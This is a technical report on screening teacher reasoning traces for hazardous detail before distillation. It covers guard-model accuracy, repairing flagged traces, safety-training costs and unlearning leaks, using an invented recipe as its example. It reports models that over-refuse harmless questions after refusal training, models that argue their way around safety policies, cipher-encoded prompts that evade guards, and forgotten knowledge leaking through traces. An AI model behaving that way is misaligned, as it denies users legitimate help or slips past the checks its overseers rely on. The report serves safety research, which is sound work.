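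The table gives F1 for five of the 18 guards, which don't include ReasoningShield, and the average for all 18.

| Guard | Prompts | Traces | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.27% | 84.26% | 86.11% |
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.17% | 82.57% | 84.15% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.43% | 75.73% | 83.64% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 73.14% | 63.08% | 65.95% |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 66.52% | 50.73% | 62.92% |
| Average of 18 guards | 75.75% | 66.31% | 70.53% |

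The best guard model on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, was only about two points worse on traces than on answers. It missed 13.65% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 15.77% of safe ones, compared with 10.60% and 14.76% for answers.

The choice of guard matters much more than the gap between traces and answers. *ThinkSafe* filters its training traces with LlamaGuard-3-8B, which scores 63.08% on this benchmark, about what a guard would get by flagging every trace. But LlamaGuard-3-8B produces many more false negatives than false positives, so a filter built on it would let a lot of unsafe traces through.

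Traces aren't always harder to screen than final answers, either. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tests safety classifiers on human-labelled output from reasoning models. Scores ranged from 59.3% for LlamaGuard-4 to 85.4% for one version of Qwen3Guard. LlamaGuard-3 scored 72.0% on this test and 67.9% on ordinary answers from BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied the prompts. The Qwen team included reasoning text in Qwen3Guard's training data, which may partly explain its high score. The 8-billion-parameter version scored about eight points lower on the traces in *TRACE*.

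Half of the models that wrote the records in *TRACE* were edited to suppress refusals, which also affects how far its rates apply to distillation. As a result, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers are unsafe, so many of the unsafe traces must come before unsafe answers, which an answer check would catch anyway. The 13.65% false-negative rate covers all unsafe traces. It could be higher for those that end in a refusal, because the safe conclusion might mislead the guard. Li and colleagues suspect this happened with the guards they tested.

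The high share of unsafe traces also raises F1. If YuFeng-XGuard-8B kept the same error rates on a dataset in which only 1% of traces were unsafe, its precision would fall from 82% to about 5%, and its F1 from 84% to about 10%.

Trace screening is also weaker when prompts use a cipher or similar encoding to hide a harmful request. YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on traces from such prompts fell to 38.85%. This matters more for safety examples that developers build from jailbreak prompts than for ordinary training data.

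### Finding the dangerous passage

A verdict that a trace is unsafe is more useful if it shows which part is unsafe. *TRACE* compared the words that guards cited as evidence with the words annotators had marked. Only three families of guards explain their verdicts, and the best of them scored 14.88% for overlap on traces. The score for answers was lower, at 13.71%, so the problem isn't specific to long reasoning.

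Li and colleagues report a much better figure for ReasoningShield-3B. On 120 risky traces, human reviewers judged that its analysis identified relevant evidence 89.2% of the time. This test was easier because the guard only had to find one passage that supported the correct label. Finding one passage may be enough to help a person review a trace, but it doesn't show that a program could safely remove everything dangerous.

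Qwen3Guard also has a version that labels text token by token. In answers, it first flagged unsafe content in the sentence where human annotators had marked its start about 86% of the time. When the text included reasoning, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes the difficulty of screening traces to their informal, unstructured style.

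### An invented dataset

Suppose a developer has 100,000 records, of which 1,000 have hazardous traces. The teacher gave a safe answer in 600 of those and a harmful one in the other 400. The remaining 99,000 records are clean throughout.

A perfect answer-only screen would remove 400 records and leave 600 hazardous traces in the dataset. A trace screen with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would catch 800 hazardous traces and leave 200, but it would also discard 4,950 of the 99,000 clean records. About six of every seven records it flagged would be clean.

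To include a prompt screen, suppose that 700 of the hazardous traces come from prompts on plainly dangerous topics and 3,000 clean records, mostly good refusals, have prompts on the same topics. The table also shows the trace screen with the error rates that *TRACE* reports for YuFeng-XGuard-8B.

| Screen | Hazardous traces left | Clean records lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0 |
| Perfect prompt screen | 300 | 3,000 |
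| Perfect answer screen | 600 | 0 |
| Trace screen, 80% recall, 5% false positives | 200 | 4,950 |
| The same trace screen plus the perfect answer screen | 120 | 4,950 |
| Trace screen with the error rates from *TRACE* | About 140 | About 15,600 |

The row with both screens assumes that the trace screen catches hazardous traces equally well whether their final answers are safe or harmful. On that assumption, adding it to the answer screen removes another 480 hazardous traces, along with about ten clean records for each one.

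A 5% loss would not be spread evenly across the dataset. A guard probably raises few false alarms on algebra and many on virology or network security, so the student could lose most of its training data on legitimate science. The 15,600 in the last row is probably too high for a dataset that is mostly mathematics and code, because the safe traces in *TRACE* include responses to harmful prompts, which are much easier to mistake for unsafe ones.

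A developer can measure false positives by reading a sample of flagged records, but measuring recall is harder. After the 80% screen, 94,250 records remain and 200 of them are hazardous. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about two hazardous records, too few to estimate recall usefully.

### Checking a long trace in pieces

Checking each part of a trace separately can keep a guard model from missing a short hazardous passage. Li and colleagues cut 200 traces into 100-token pieces and marked a trace unsafe if the guard flagged any piece. LlamaGuard-4's F1 rose from 50.7% to 76.7%, and WildGuard's from 63.9% to 85.3%. Both remained below ReasoningShield-3B, which scored 92.5% on whole traces.

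The difficulty is that every piece is another chance for a false alarm. If the guard wrongly flags a clean piece with probability *f*, and its errors on different pieces are independent, the chance that it flags a clean trace of *k* pieces is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

With 20 pieces and a 1% error rate per piece, the chance of a false alarm on a clean trace is about 18%. In the invented dataset, the developer would lose about 18,000 clean records. DeepSeek's records average 5,355 tokens, or about 54 pieces of 100 tokens, which raises the chance to about 42%. To keep it at 5% for a 20-piece trace, the developer would need an error rate of about 0.26% per piece.

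In practice, the errors won't be independent. The guard may flag a clean trace about vaccine research in a dozen places and never flag one about geometry. This clustering lowers the share of clean traces flagged, which would stay at 1% if all the false alarms fell in the same 1% of traces. For 20 pieces, the real share should lie between 1% and 18%, and a developer can measure it by running the guard on traces already known to be clean.

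Cutting up a trace also removes context. "Fifty minutes in a low oven" looks harmless in a piece that doesn't say which loaf it is for. The guard could reread everything from the beginning each time it reaches a new piece, as the Qwen team did to imitate live monitoring, but for a trace of 4,000 tokens in steps of 32, it would read 252,000 tokens, 63 times the length of the trace. A developer screening finished records can avoid this rereading by checking the whole trace once and then checking overlapping pieces.

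### Why general safety labels fit poorly

Most of these guards look for many kinds of harm. Qwen3Guard's categories include sexual content, copyright violations and political misinformation. Its violence category covers both instructions for making weapons and depictions of violence, and its non-violent crime category covers both hacking and stealing. A developer who used its "unsafe" label to find hazardous detail would also drop many records flagged for other reasons, and filtering by category wouldn't cleanly separate the hazardous records from the rest.

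Guard models and benchmarks also differ in how strictly they define unsafe content. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, WildGuard fits the labels of one benchmark well but is much too strict for another. The Qwen team added a "controversial" label for such cases, which a user can count as safe or unsafe. This label allows for different levels of strictness, but it doesn't separate a crude insult from a partial description of a dangerous procedure.

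In *HarmThoughts*, Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to making the distinction a developer needs. They labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces with 16 kinds of behaviour, one of which is providing harmful technical knowledge, details or procedures. Eight people labelled an initial sample, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the rest for $22.38, or about two cents a trace. At that rate, labelling a dataset with as many records as DeepSeek's would cost about $18,000, or more if the traces were longer.

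Detectors that read a model's internal state had F1 scores of roughly 70% to 85% when they only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones. With all 16 labels, they scored between 25% and 50%. A small language model that Kakkar and colleagues trained on their labels reached 64%, compared with 56% for the best detector without such training. These scores are averages over all the labels, so they don't measure how well a detector finds technical detail. The detectors also judged each sentence in isolation, and context would probably help.

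A search for suspicious phrases would be a weak screen. According to the same labels, in 70% of the traces that went on to give harmful help, the five sentences before the first harmful one contained no warning, excuse or other sign of what was coming. All the traces in this dataset were at least partly harmful, though, so the pattern may differ in traces that end in a refusal.

Even a perfect screen for hazardous detail would still pass refusals with weak vacillation, which can leave a student easier to attack.

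### Classifiers for biology, chemistry and cyberattacks

A specialised classifier should be better suited to hazardous detail, but it has its own problem with false alarms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied classifiers that detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a language model's internal state as it processes a conversation. Earlier versions often relied on a few high-scoring words, so they flagged harmless discussions between experts who used the same vocabulary as an attacker.

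The new version of the classifier averages the eight highest scores among 16-token stretches of text, so one alarming word has less influence. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it caught about 36% more harmful ones than the earlier method. Because the stretches overlap, all eight can fit within 23 tokens, so a short dangerous passage in a long trace could still trigger the classifier.

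He and colleagues tested it on exchanges between users and assistants. The exchanges about weapons averaged about 3,000 tokens, so length alone shouldn't rule out using the method on traces. But a trace may repeat a harmful request several times in reasoning about how to refuse it, and the classifier might wrongly label this as harmful help.

*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) describes BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier that reads only the prompt and separates requests to design toxins from requests to design harmless proteins. One reason for reading only the prompt is that checking the biology of a model's output takes too much computing to do in real time. A developer screening training data has no user waiting, so a slower and more thorough check may be practical.

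Hazardous detail in a trace might not be in ordinary language. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested whether language models could recognise dangerous biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent genes or proteins. None of the five models performed nearly as well as a specialised classifier, which caught 72% of the dangerous sequences with about 1% false positives. The 72% figure is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 89%. A developer whose teacher model writes out sequences in its traces would need a tool like this alongside a text guard.

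Nobody seems to have published a test of a specialised biology or chemistry classifier on reasoning traces. The nearest evidence is ReasoningShield-3B's results by subject. It had a recall of 92.8% and a precision of 90.6% on cybersecurity, and 92.9% and 93.7% on prohibited items. The cybersecurity figures are encouraging, although that category also includes tricking people into revealing passwords. The figures for prohibited items are harder to interpret because the category combines chemical and biological weapons with guns and illegal drugs, so a classifier could score well on it and still miss most of the hazardous biology.

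## What can be done with a trace that has been flagged?

A developer can drop the record, edit it, exclude part of it from the training loss, or replace the trace with a new one. Dropping the record is simplest and is probably good enough for a large dataset of mathematics and code. For a set of safety examples, where most prompts are dangerous, generating new traces is the best-supported option. An early study found that training on refusals could halve a model's reasoning score, but later work has reduced the decline to about a point or less for some student models.

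### Six options for one record

In the record where a user asks for the bakery's secret ginger loaf recipe, the trace might read: "The bakery keeps this recipe secret. Let me see if I can work it out. 340 grams of rye flour, treacle warmed to 60 degrees, fifty minutes in a low oven, a night wrapped in cloth. That would come out just like theirs, so I shouldn't share it." The final answer is an apology.

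| Option | What the student reads | What it is trained to write | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the record | Nothing | Nothing | The student has one refusal fewer to learn from |
| Cut the passage | The trace without the recipe | The same text | The reasoning skips a step, and the gap may hint at what was there |
| End the trace early | The first sentence, then a refusal | The same text | The student may refuse too readily |
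| Rewrite or summarise | A version without the recipe | The same text | The recipe may survive in other words |
| Exclude the passage from the loss | The whole original trace | Everything except the recipe | The student still learns to write the sentence that leads into it |
| Generate a new trace | The new trace | The same text | The new trace may contain the recipe too |

The choice between dropping and rewriting a record also matters when a guard model has flagged it by mistake. Dropping the record loses all its reasoning, whereas rewriting it could keep most of that reasoning.

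### Dropping records

Dropping the whole record is certain to remove the recipe, but it also removes the refusal. Unsafe traces with safe answers seem to be more common when a request is disguised, so the remaining refusals will tend to be of openly harmful requests.

*ThinkSafe* tests an extreme version of dropping flagged records, in which five responses to each prompt are sampled from the student and the prompt is kept only if a guard model labels all five safe. A prompt that the student handles safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of being kept, and one that it handles safely half the time has a 3% chance. After training on the surviving prompts, Qwen3-8B's average failure rate, which combines harmful responses with refusals of harmless questions, was 21.3%, up from 19.6%. Dropping single flagged records is less severe, so its effect should be smaller.

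A student may also need very few refusals. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on only ten safety records. Its average rate of safe responses rose from 38.3% to between 88.4% and 98.2%, depending on which of three datasets supplied the ten. But the student also became far too cautious. It had refused none of the harmless questions in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, and after training it refused between 48% and 70% of them. The number of refusals may therefore matter less than including harmless examples alongside them.

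### Cutting the passage or stopping before it

If the developer deletes the recipe, "That would come out just like theirs" no longer refers to anything. A few such records would hardly matter, but a student trained on thousands might learn to write reasoning that skips steps. If the developer cuts only the numbers, the student still learns that the loaf needs rye flour, warm treacle and a night in cloth. A wider cut is safer, especially since guard models are poor at marking where a dangerous passage begins and ends.

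Removing a large section of a flagged trace can still leave the sentence "Let me see if I can work it out" in place. A model trained on the trace then learns to write that sentence, and if it learned the recipe in pretraining, it may go on to write the missing part.

Ending the trace early avoids this, as long as the developer cuts before the lead-in. The repaired trace would be "The bakery keeps this recipe secret, so I should decline", followed by the apology. This reasoning is complete, and the short and template traces in the Tsinghua and Huawei study suggest that a student can learn to refuse well from very little text.

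Removing the trace altogether is riskier. In *ThinkSafe*, removing traces from refusals while keeping them for harmless prompts raised the average failure rate of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student from 19.1% to 33.7% and lowered Qwen3-4B's reasoning score from 77.2% to 57.8%. The smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, became slightly safer but also lost some reasoning ability. *ThinkSafe* suggests, but doesn't test, that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts habits the student has already learned.

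A developer who has only the answer can at least avoid teaching the student to skip its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes leaving the empty reasoning block in the record but excluding it from the loss. The student still learns the answer, but training no longer rewards it for writing an empty trace.

### Rewriting the trace

Rewriting a flagged trace can remove the hazardous detail and repair the reasoning around it. *GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with 230 unsafe traces that the student model wrote in response to harmful prompts. A stronger model rewrites each trace to keep the student's style but leave out the dangerous content and end in a stable refusal.

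Yan and colleagues' method trains an existing model to stop disclosing information, but their argument for rewriting also applies to training data, because methods that only suppress content don't specify what the model should write instead. In a test where models had to forget selected facts, lowering the probability of a fact led one model to invent a false substitute. Training on refusals in the answer alone did not reliably change the reasoning before it. A third method, which disrupted the model's internal representation of the content, often led to repetition or broken reasoning tags.

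They also changed the loss weighting in the stage that first teaches the replacement. They averaged the loss over the trace and the answer separately, then weighted the two averages equally. For a record with a 4,000-token trace and a 30-token refusal, this raises the refusal's share of the weight from 0.7% to about 50%.

Rewriting is the natural choice when the prompt is harmless. If the user asked why ginger loaves keep well, ending the trace in a refusal would teach the student to refuse an innocent question. A rewrite can drop the quantities and keep the part about sugar and moisture. A summary would do the same, but it would probably omit steps the student could have learned from.

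When a model rewrites a flagged trace, the main danger is that it keeps the hazardous detail. Changing the wording is no protection, since paraphrasing made the equation that Ma and colleagues planted easier to recover from the student model. The rewritten trace therefore needs screening again.

If a rewrite of a flagged trace fails, the developer should drop the record. Xie and colleagues had the student model reword safety records in its own style, and restored the original text whenever the new version ran too long or commented on the task. That was reasonable for their purpose, but with a flagged trace it would put the hazardous detail back.

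### Leaving the passage out of the loss

Loss masking keeps the passage in the record but doesn't train the student to write it. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the tokens of the trace and the answer in order, and let $m_t$ be 0 for tokens in the recipe and 1 for all others. The loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{<t})$$

The recipe tokens add nothing to this sum, but they are still part of $s_{<t}$ for every later token, so the student learns to write "so I shouldn't share it" in response to the quantities. If the developer deletes the recipe, it is removed from $s_{<t}$ too.

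Masking an error instead of deleting it is useful when the developer wants to teach recovery, because a student can't learn to correct an error that it never sees. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) masks a wrong first answer so that the student learns to criticise and correct it without learning to make the mistake.

A developer who masks hazardous detail has to mask every mention of it, because any later sentence that repeats a quantity still trains the student to write it. The lead-in needs masking too, or the student learns to start writing the recipe. The masked text also stays in the dataset, so publishing the training data publishes the recipe.

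The student may learn from the masked text, because training adjusts how it uses that text to predict later tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compares masking with replacing each unwanted token with a neutral placeholder, which is also left out of the loss. In its pretraining experiments on medicine, models trained with placeholders needed about four times as much medical text as the masked models to catch up with an unfiltered model. After refusal training, the placeholder models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, while the masked models refused slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The gap between the two methods could be smaller in fine-tuning on traces, which involves far less text, but a placeholder looks like the better choice when the student doesn't need to read the passage.

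In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared masking with rewriting on reasoning in which a model recognised that a request was harmful and then argued for answering it anyway. For masking, they kept the original reasoning, added a passage in which the model checks and corrects itself, and trained only on that passage and the final response. For rewriting, they rewrote the faulty steps and trained on the whole text. Both methods started from the same pool of 15,000 harmful prompts.

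| Student | Version | Average harmfulness | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 41.7 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Masked | 11.5 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Rewritten | 11.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Before training | 39.8 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | Masked | 9.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Rewritten | 6.1 | 84.9 |

Masking and rewriting did about equally well with the smaller student model, but rewriting did better with the larger one. Masking teaches a student to recover from unsafe reasoning rather than avoid it, so the student might still write a dangerous passage before correcting itself. A safety score based on the final answer wouldn't detect that.

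### Generating new traces under safety instructions

Three projects built whole training sets from newly generated traces. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 harmful prompts and instructed it to watch for risks and refuse clearly. They had noticed that when they gave the model detailed safety policies, it sometimes got around them by arguing that a request belonged in a more lenient category. The Tsinghua and Huawei study later reused their instruction.

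In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) sorted 40,961 harmful prompts into eight categories and gave DeepSeek-R1 the matching policy with each one. GPT-4o then scored every trace and answer from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the right rules, and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 records, about 6%, got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of categories and sources. A filter this strict would discard some of the cases where the model argued its way around a policy, which may be why the policies worked.

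In *ThinkSafe*, the student writes its own traces under an instruction to refuse.

| Method | Source of the traces | Records | What the filter checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 15,000 | The answer: whether the response explicitly refused |
| STAR-1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | Trace and answer |
| ThinkSafe | The student | Varies by student | Trace and answer |

RealSafe-R1's filter is the weakest of these at catching hazardous detail. RealSafe-R1 also doesn't instruct the teacher to keep dangerous information out of the reasoning, so a trace could contain the ginger loaf recipe and still pass.

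ThinkSafe's guard model, LlamaGuard-3-8B, checked the full response, but it misses many unsafe traces. It rejected only 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's responses to harmful prompts, so the traces could have been safe or the guard could have missed the unsafe ones. The researchers got similar results with WildGuard as the filter, but they used LlamaGuard-3 to measure harmful responses in both cases, so the test could miss the same kinds of harmful content as the original filter.

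All three methods made students much safer on the measures each paper used. On StrongREJECT prompts reworked by the PAIR attack, RealSafe-R1 cut the 32-billion-parameter student's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1. With persuasive rewording, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.10. STAR-1 raised the average rate of safe responses from 68.4% to 96.1% for the same student, and from 35.8% to 90.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's average failure rate from 19.6% to 4.5%. On DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student, the failure rate was 19.1% with ThinkSafe and 13.6% with STAR-1.

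RealSafe-R1's training had the serious side effect of making students refuse more harmless questions. Their refusal rate on such questions in XSTest rose from 4.8% to 18.8% for the 32-billion-parameter student and from 8.4% to 88.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Every prompt in the training set was harmful, so the students had no examples of when to help. ThinkSafe's set includes harmless prompts, and Qwen3-8B refused only 1.2% of the harmless XSTest questions after training on it.

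None of the three projects tested whether a student had learned particular facts from the new traces. Even without its filter, ThinkSafe would have an advantage here, because its student writes its own traces and so can't learn a stronger teacher's hazardous knowledge from them. Training could still reinforce what the student already knows.

### The safety tax

In Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, the name refers to a loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. Sun and colleagues define it precisely. If $J(\theta_0)$ is a model's reasoning score before safety training and $J(\theta)$ is its score afterwards, then

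$$\text{safety tax} = \max\bigl(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\bigr)$$

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B on 1,000 refusals from each of two datasets. Every DirectRefusal record has the same kind of short, fixed trace, while SafeChain's traces are long and come from a DeepSeek model. With DirectRefusal, the share of harmful responses fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but the average reasoning score fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. With SafeChain, the share of harmful responses fell only to 30.8%, and the reasoning score only to 56.3%.

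Later studies found anything from a much larger tax to none. The studies used different reasoning tests, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Study | Student | Training records | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% |
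| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | DirectRefusal, reworded by the student | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek 7B student | STAR-1 | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek 32B student | STAR-1 | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| *ThinkSafe* | DeepSeek 8B student | STAR-1 | 67.7% | 64.5% |
| *ThinkSafe* | DeepSeek 8B student | Its own traces | 67.7% | 67.6% |
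| *ThinkSafe* | Qwen3-8B | DirectRefusal | 76.1% | 78.0% |

The five students that Wang and colleagues trained on STAR-1 lost an average of 1.1 points. RealSafe-R1's published averages mostly rose, but they include a truthfulness test on which every student improved. Without that test, the averages changed by between -1.9 and +1.2 points.

Even training the same student model on the same data can give opposite results. After training Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, Mao and colleagues measured a loss of 1.7 points, while *ThinkSafe* reports a gain of 2.5. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little. Both evaluations included AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth more than three points.

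The large losses need another explanation. Xie and colleagues attribute them to the difference in style between the safety records and the student's own writing. When they trained on 600 DirectRefusal records, accuracy rose from 29.0% with none of the records reworded by the student to 66.4% with all of them reworded. A swap in *ThinkSafe* also supports this explanation. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points after training on safety traces from a DeepSeek student of similar size. But style can't be the only factor, since Qwen3-8B lost nothing after training on DirectRefusal's fixed traces.

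The strength of the training probably matters too. Huang et al. and Xie et al. updated all of a student's weights, at a learning rate five times that used for STAR-1 and ten times that used for RealSafe-R1. In *ThinkSafe*, every method used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Xie et al. also tried a version of LoRA. When they used it with reworded records, the student gave safe responses 98.7% of the time and its reasoning score was 59.2%, slightly higher than before training. The same light training on the original records didn't make the student any safer.

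All these studies ran safety training as a separate stage, after the student had learned to reason. A developer who repairs flagged traces in a dataset like DeepSeek's would instead mix the repaired traces with hundreds of thousands of mathematics and code records. The student would keep practising long reasoning, so it should lose much less reasoning ability than in the worst of these results, although none of the studies tested this.

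## How can a trained student be tested for hazardous detail, and can the detail be removed?

To test a student for hazardous detail, a developer has to grade both its traces and its answers, and compare them with those of its base model. Removing the detail is harder, because current methods tend to leave some of it in the traces, garble the student's reasoning on the topic, or hide the detail without deleting it. In ordinary language models, a little further training often brings removed knowledge back. If the detail came from the training traces, retraining the base model on screened records is probably more reliable than trying to remove the detail from the student.

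### Why a good score on answers isn't enough

A student trained on the detailed bakery refusals might list the ginger loaf quantities in its reasoning before every refusal, and a tester who read only its answers would pass it.

Li, Chen and Ding (*CiPO*, 2026) produced a student much like this. They collected 260 questions about private details of public figures whose answers DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student had memorised. They trained it to say "I don't know" to half of them, computing the loss only on its answers. Its accuracy on that half fell from 80% to 5%, but a leak score for its traces fell only from 0.79 to 0.64. (The student also stopped answering most of the other questions.) With a newer DeepSeek student based on Qwen3-8B, answer accuracy fell from 82% to 26%, but the leak score fell only from 0.87 to 0.85.

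Leaving out the trace can also expose knowledge that a model seems to have forgotten. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) trained a model on *R-TOFU*, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors, in which each question has a trace and an answer. They then tried to make the model forget some of the authors. Some forgotten facts came back when the researchers forced the model to skip or shorten its reasoning. A tester should therefore run the student with full, short and empty traces.

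### A fuller test

The developer gives the student and its base model the same WMDP questions and scores the traces and answers of both. The base model may need a prompt telling it to reason step by step. A higher score for the student is a sign that it may have learned hazardous detail from the training traces, but better reasoning alone could also explain it.

WMDP covers a broad field, so a student could learn five dangerous facts without a visible change in its score. It makes sense to add questions about the specific passages that a guard model flagged in the training traces. For these questions, the developer can also compare the probability each model assigns to the true detail, as in the four-way bakery experiment.

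Test results also depend on the type of question. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared direct questions with questions that need several steps of inference. For five unlearning methods, the multi-step questions recovered more of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in most of the models.

Testers also need more than one response per question. *Leak@k* (2025) scored the worst of several responses to questions about invented authors. For a model that had undergone unlearning with a method called NPO, the leak score rose from 0.21 with one response to 0.75 with 128. The score also rose, from 0.17 to 0.62, for a model that was retrained without data on those authors and could only guess. Testers who sample repeatedly need a control like this to avoid mistaking lucky guesses for knowledge.

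A test that scores the trace separately from the answer can miss leaks if it misidentifies where the trace ends. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, taught two DeepSeek students a distinctive phrase for each of 60 invented authors, then applied unlearning to the answers alone. The 8-billion-parameter student often left out the tag that closes its reasoning, so the scoring program treated the whole output as the answer. The program reported leaks in only 8% of traces, although the student still produced every phrase. A tester should therefore search the full output too.

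In the 7-billion-parameter student, the phrase appeared in 83% of traces but only 60% of answers. When the researchers replaced the trace with a short neutral line, the share of answers containing the phrase fell to 37% in one training run and reached 100% in another. They concluded that a gap between traces and answers neither proves nor rules out hidden knowledge in the weights. Hazardous detail in a trace is a problem whether or not the weights also hold it.

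### Unlearning and RMU

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves, as far as possible, as if it had never seen certain data. The developer supplies a forget set, which covers the knowledge to remove, and a retain set of unrelated text.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, is a method that the makers of WMDP introduced in 2024. It works on the numbers that a middle layer of the model produces as it reads a text. Let $M_\theta(x)$ be those numbers for a text *x*, $\theta_0$ the original parameters, *u* a random vector and *c* a constant that sets its size. The forget and retain losses are

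$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2, \qquad \ell_r = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

and training minimises $\ell_f + \gamma\,\ell_r$, where γ sets the balance between them. The forget loss pushes the model's internal state on hazardous text toward a meaningless value, which leaves the later layers with little to work from. The retain loss keeps its state on other text close to what it was.

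Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to two of DeepSeek's students in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, using biology articles as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. The 8-billion-parameter student's accuracy on WMDP fell from 61.8% to 30.7%, fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its answers suggested that RMU had removed most of the material.

### The leaks that remained

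The researchers then gave OpenAI's o3-mini the question and the correct answer, and had it grade each trace from 1 to 4. The bakery examples here are invented and use a question about how long the secret loaf bakes.

| Grade | What the trace contains | Bakery example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repetition or irrelevant text | "The loaf, wait, the loaf" |
| 2 | Knowledge relevant to the question | "It bakes in a low oven" |
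| 3 | A correct reason to reject a wrong option | "Ten minutes would leave it raw" |
| 4 | Support for the correct option | "It must be fifty minutes" |

Grades 2 to 4 counted as leaks. After unlearning with RMU, the share of traces that leaked fell from 72.5% to 19.7% for the 8-billion-parameter student and from 86.5% to 31.2% for the 14-billion-parameter student. In one example, the student's trace correctly explains why option C is right, but its final answer is A.

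The 19.7% is a share of all the test questions, including those the student still answered correctly, so some of these leaks may have preceded right answers that an answer test would have counted. Guesses could also have inflated the figure. A student that lacked the knowledge but argued fluently for a random option would support the right one a quarter of the time, and each of those traces would get a 4. Wang, Fan and colleagues don't report grades for a model known to lack the knowledge, so it's hard to say how many of the leaks were lucky guesses. Their printed examples include correct technical explanations, which are unlikely to come from guessing.

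The result also doesn't show that the students learned this biology from DeepSeek-R1's traces rather than in pretraining. In the studies that use invented authors, the researchers taught the models the facts with records that usually state them in both the trace and the answer. These studies show that knowledge can appear in a student's traces, but not that the student learned it from a teacher's traces.

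### Empty traces and reflection words

Wang, Fan and colleagues tried two simple fixes on top of RMU. One started each response with an empty pair of think tags so that the student would skip its reasoning. The leak rate barely changed, at 18.9% for the smaller student and 27.5% for the larger, and the student often kept reasoning after the closing tag.

The other fix was a penalty during training on words such as "wait", "but" and "however", which often mark a new step in a trace. That gave leak rates of 19.6% and 28.3%. The researchers explain that the penalty applied after short stretches of text, whereas a model tends to write these words once it has been reasoning for a while. A simpler problem is that a student can state a fact without writing "wait" first. The penalty also lowered the smaller student's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 86.4% to 80.0%.

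### R²MU

Their own method, R²MU, extends RMU to the reasoning itself:

1. Split each document in the forget set into segments.
2. Put a cue such as the opening think tag before each segment, so that the student writes a trace about it.
3. Apply RMU's forget loss to these traces as well as to the documents.
4. Add a retain loss on mathematical traces from DeepSeek-R1, so that the student's internal state during ordinary reasoning stays close to the original.

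The full loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{RMU}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{unthink}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{CoT}}$$

where the "unthink" term comes from step 3 and the "CoT" (chain-of-thought) term from step 4. Setting both α and β to 1 worked well for the smaller student.

The reasoning score in this table is the average of two mathematics tests and GPQA. MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge.

| Student | Version | Traces that leak | Correct WMDP answers | Reasoning score | MMLU |
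|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Before unlearning | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B | RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B | R²MU without step 4 | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| 8B | R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B | Before unlearning | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B | RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
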